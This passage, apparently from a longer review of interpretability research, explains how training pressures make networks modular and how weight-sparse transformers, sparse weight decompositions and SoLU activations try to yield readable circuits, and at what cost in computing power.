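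Related categories, such as different kinds of dog, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. The ablation results were more mixed. In the layer used for the table, removing a group reduced accuracy on its own categories by 11.0 percentage points more than on the others, but the gap was almost as large in an ordinary network, at 10.6 points. In the next layer, the gap was 18.2 points with competition and 6.8 points in the ordinary network, which is clearer evidence that competition made the groups specialise.

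Switching off the losing groups during training made each group able to work alone but left them poor at working together. In a network with competition in two layers, accuracy was 59.4% with one group active in each layer and 36.2% with all groups active.

### Comparing the causes

Some of these pressures act on the wiring and others on what neurons represent. Penalising connections or rewarding clusterability can separate groups of neurons without giving them different jobs, as the retina control and the arbitrary blocks show. Penalising activity or adding activity-dependent noise can give neurons different jobs, but only if mixing the factors requires more activity. Changing goals favour modules only if the goals share subproblems.

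Ordinary training includes weak versions of some of these pressures. The standard penalty on squared weights does little to separate tasks, but ReLU neurons cannot have negative activity. Dropout also acts as noise that grows with activity, since switching off a neuron with activity h changes its output by h. Qian and colleagues found that dropout produced modules in their networks. This fits the results of Filan and colleagues, whose digit classifiers differed more from their shuffled copies when trained with dropout.

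Most of the evidence comes from small networks trained on tasks that researchers designed to be divisible. The largest models in these experiments were GPT-2 small and small image networks such as ResNet-18. Natural language has no agreed list of independent factors, and many of its regularities overlap, so it is unclear how cleanly the same pressures would divide a large language model. The exponential need for data is a particular obstacle, but it applies to finding an unknown division among many factors at once and might be less severe if a model could learn a few at a time.

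## Can readable circuits be trained for, and what does it cost?

Connection penalties and noise can divide a small network into modules, but the inside of a module may still be unreadable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to produce readable circuits in language models by requiring almost every weight to be exactly zero. They expected that a neuron with only a few connections would be less likely to mix concepts, and that people could follow the connections that remained. The resulting models contain some very small circuits but need far more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability.

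### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the share they kept, usually over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero could return if a later step made it large enough to be kept. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero.

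To look for circuits, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python uses different syntax to add to each.

For each task, the researchers trained a mask that removes nodes by fixing them at their average activations. The mask is similar to those of Csordás and colleagues, which remove weights. A node is a very small part of the model, such as one neuron or one number in an attention head's query, key or value, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The researchers aimed to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 nats on the task, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

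On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the restriction on weights) that predicted Python code about equally well. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the model could not easily replace it.

### A circuit that closes strings

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for either type of opening quote, so it detects quotes. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.

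A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. Suppose the key is 8 at the opening quote and 0 at each of 20 other tokens, and the query is always 1. The head then gives the opening quote a share of

e⁸ / (e⁸ + 20) ≈ 0.99

of its attention. Its output is therefore almost exactly the value stored there, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. That output raises the score of the matching closing quote.

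The circuit's main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the model uses only 9 of them to close strings. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text. The description therefore explains how the model closes strings, but not everything these components do.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. One of the circuits tracks a variable's type in two steps. When the code creates a variable called "current" as an empty set, one attention head copies the name "current" to the position of the token for the set. A later head uses the name to find that position and copies the type from it. Induction heads rely on an earlier head in much the same way.

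### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

In another task, the model must close a list with one square bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The circuit first detects opening brackets. An attention head then gives every token equal weight, so its output is proportional to the fraction of tokens that are opening brackets. A second head applies a threshold, and the model predicts two closing brackets if the fraction is above it.

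This method should fail in predictable ways. Suppose the threshold is 0.075. Among 20 tokens, a flat list has one opening bracket (a fraction of 0.05) and a nested list has two (0.10), so the model gets both right. But a nested list with two opening brackets among 40 tokens also has a fraction of 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat one. If a comment before a flat list brings the count to two opening brackets among 20 tokens, the fraction rises to 0.10, and the model should mistake the list for a nested one.

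Both kinds of mistake occurred. The complete model failed on long lists, as the pruned circuit did, which is good evidence that the circuit describes what the model does. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use the same method, but the shared failure doesn't establish this, because any method that averages over the whole text would have trouble with long lists.

The bracket circuit is also less isolated than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simplified description omits 59 other nodes with 1,217 more edges. Gao and colleagues report that in circuits for harder tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also have other functions, although less so than in dense models.

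### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuit

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, although on one of the three tasks only some sparse models did, and the difference was small.

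Drori then invented a nonsense task: continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit that did this with over 95% accuracy using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she". The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so pruning probably assembled the circuit from parts with other roles.

Another test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using either the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it must mainly have used the first name. Many of the pruned circuits almost always failed on these same-gender prompts.

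Part of the explanation is that removing nodes changes how the remaining ones affect the output. The last normalisation layer rescales its input to a standard size, so it can amplify a weak signal after pruning removes the stronger ones. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger.

These results do not show that the Python circuits are wrong. Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activations, which Drori thinks may give more faithful circuits. With averages, though, the pronoun circuit needed about 100 nodes. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results are weak evidence about sparse training itself. The bracket circuit is supported by more than its size, because studying it led to a correct prediction of how the unpruned model would fail.

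### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied randomly chosen weights from the MLP layers, without pruning. They asked when each weight matters across text like the model's training data.

For each weight, they compared the model's predictions with and without it and collected the passages where the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of those passages. Each description was a short Python function, such as one that returns true when the current token is "import" or "from".

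To score a description, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied:

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

Here L₀ is the normal loss, L_off is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_f is the loss with the weight present only where the description applies. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats, and restoring it in the described places reduces that increase to 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. Restoring the weight only in the other places should have little effect, because otherwise the description has missed places where the weight matters. A description passed if restoring the weight where it applied recovered at least 75% of the increase in loss and restoring it only elsewhere recovered at most 25%. The description also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens, which rules out descriptions that are nearly always true.

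The researchers tested each weight's best description on the text it was based on, then on new text. In the strictest test, they used ten new samples and counted a weight only if its average score reliably passed.

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
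| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The drop from 12.0% to 0.4% for Pythia-70m shows how easily a description can fit a weight by chance. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and a training corpus.

The percentages count only nonzero weights. If Drori's models each had room for 100,000 weights, the sparse one would keep about 2,000, of which roughly 190 would pass the strictest test and 1,810 would fail. In the dense one, 1,500 would pass and 98,500 would fail. Sparse training may therefore reduce the number of readable weights, but it removes far more unreadable ones.

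In the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights still failed, but they may still have a readable role. Many have such small effects that noise overwhelms the measurement. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that change the loss by at least 0.0001 nats passed. The descriptions also rarely covered anything beyond two or three neighbouring tokens, and they could not express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points on a less strict test, although the four models ranked in the same order. Some weights may have failed because they serve several unrelated purposes, but the test cannot show how many.

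A weight that passes the test is also only partly explained, because the test shows when the weight matters but not what it computes. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, but its nine input weights have separate descriptions, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Labelling the neuron "detects numbers" would hide these differences.

### The price of sparse weights

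For a model of a given width, keeping fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the loss worse. Gao and colleagues could improve both by widening the model without adding nonzero weights. A wider model has more possible positions for those weights, and their positions also carry information. Specifying the positions of 1 million nonzero weights takes about 4.7 million bits if there are 10 million possible positions, and about 11.4 million bits if there are 1 billion. Widening the model also leaves each neuron with fewer connections on average.

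Training the sparse models for longer lowered their loss but generally made their circuits larger.

The largest drawback of sparse models is the computing power they need. Gao and colleagues estimate that training and using them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much as for dense models of comparable ability. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose units, which can handle scattered weights. Better training methods could reduce the computation needed, since many neurons in the current models end up permanently inactive, but the researchers expect that networks with scattered zeros will never be as efficient as dense ones.

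In 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reported difficulty keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

### Linking sparse circuits to dense models

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests addressing the inefficiency either by finding more efficient ways to train readable models or by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

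Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at the second by training a sparse model alongside a dense one that was already trained, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. Training penalised inaccurate translations. It also ran hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalised them when their predictions differed from the dense model's.

The researchers then gave the models a string that began with a double quote. In the sparse model, they changed the channel for quote type to the value it would have for a single quote, and translated this change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used four-layer models. The results show that a readable part of a sparse model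 can help control a dense one, but these two models were trained to correspond, and a sparse model trained independently might use different circuits from the dense one.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense weights themselves. They approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit, which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can then look for circuits among these units without training a separate sparse model.

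When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, the loss was 3.90 nats. Adjusting the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, and training the sparse model used 2.9 billion. The method therefore needs far fewer tokens when a dense model already exists, but this comparison leaves out the tokens used to train GPT-2 itself.

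Yan and colleagues also used the method to replace one matrix in a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, and found circuits with fewer connections than those from the other methods they tested. They have not decomposed that whole model, and the GPT-2 version kept about a third of its weights, far more than 1 in 1,000. Evidence that the new units are readable is also limited. In a circuit for comparing numbers, they inspected six highly ranked units and found that four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements.

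### Making neurons compete

Changing the activation function is much cheaper than removing weights. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function in a transformer's MLP layers with

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

The exponentials give a large activation most of the total, so it suppresses smaller ones. In a layer of eight neurons, for example, if a feature activates only one neuron, with a strength of 4, SoLU reduces that activation to about 3.5. If the feature instead activates four neurons with a strength of 2 each, the activation vector has the same length, but SoLU reduces each activation to about 0.44. SoLU therefore favours features that activate a single neuron each.

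SoLU alone made neurons seem much more readable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after SoLU brought the loss to within about 0.01 nats of that of ordinary models, in models with up to 50 billion parameters.

To compare readability, the researchers looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which kind of model it came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single idea explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60% in models with one to 40 layers, and from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model. The increase in the 64-layer model is about five neurons in samples of 60, which could easily be due to chance.

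The normalisation step complicates the result because it rescales every set of activations to the same overall size. In the eight-neuron example, the feature spread over four neurons becomes as strong overall as the one with its own neuron. Features that SoLU seems to suppress can therefore still affect the rest of the model.

One researcher sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Many more of its weak activations were unrelated to those words after normalisation than before it. Elhage and colleagues suspect that SoLU makes some features easier to read while hiding others in small activations. They later became more pessimistic about their test because it considers only strong activations.

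In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) imposed a stricter limit on a small model trained on children's stories, keeping only the eight most active of 8,192 neurons on in each MLP layer for any token. A language model described 100 neurons and used the descriptions to predict which passages activated them. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, where guessing would score 50%. The score for a dense model of the same width was 66.7%, so extra neurons alone did not produce most of the improvement.

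The dense model with the same loss had 1,024 neurons per layer. The readable version needed eight times as many, although few were active at once. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons, as superposition predicts.

### Unused solutions and expensive ones

Gao and colleagues found that, for a model of a given width, forcing most weights to zero raised the loss. Ordinary training could in principle produce sparse weights too, since a dense network can set any of its weights to zero, but it finds a denser solution with a lower loss.

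With enough extra width, a readable solution can match the loss of a less readable one, as the model with eight active neurons shows. An ordinary model may be too narrow for that solution. Hardware contributes indirectly, because engineers build dense layers of moderate width to suit graphics processors, and sharing neurons can lower the loss in such layers. Gradient descent itself does not favour weights that suit the hardware, because the loss does not include running time.

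Networks sometimes don't learn a readable solution even when it would not increase the loss. The toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues are one example, and Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 may be another. SoLU might be a similar case in language models, but only if it does more than move unreadable features into weak activations.

The evidence suggests that the main obstacle to training language models with readable whole circuits is the extra width and computing power required, but this evidence comes from small models and simple tasks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. For those tasks, extra width and computing power would not be enough to produce a readable circuit.
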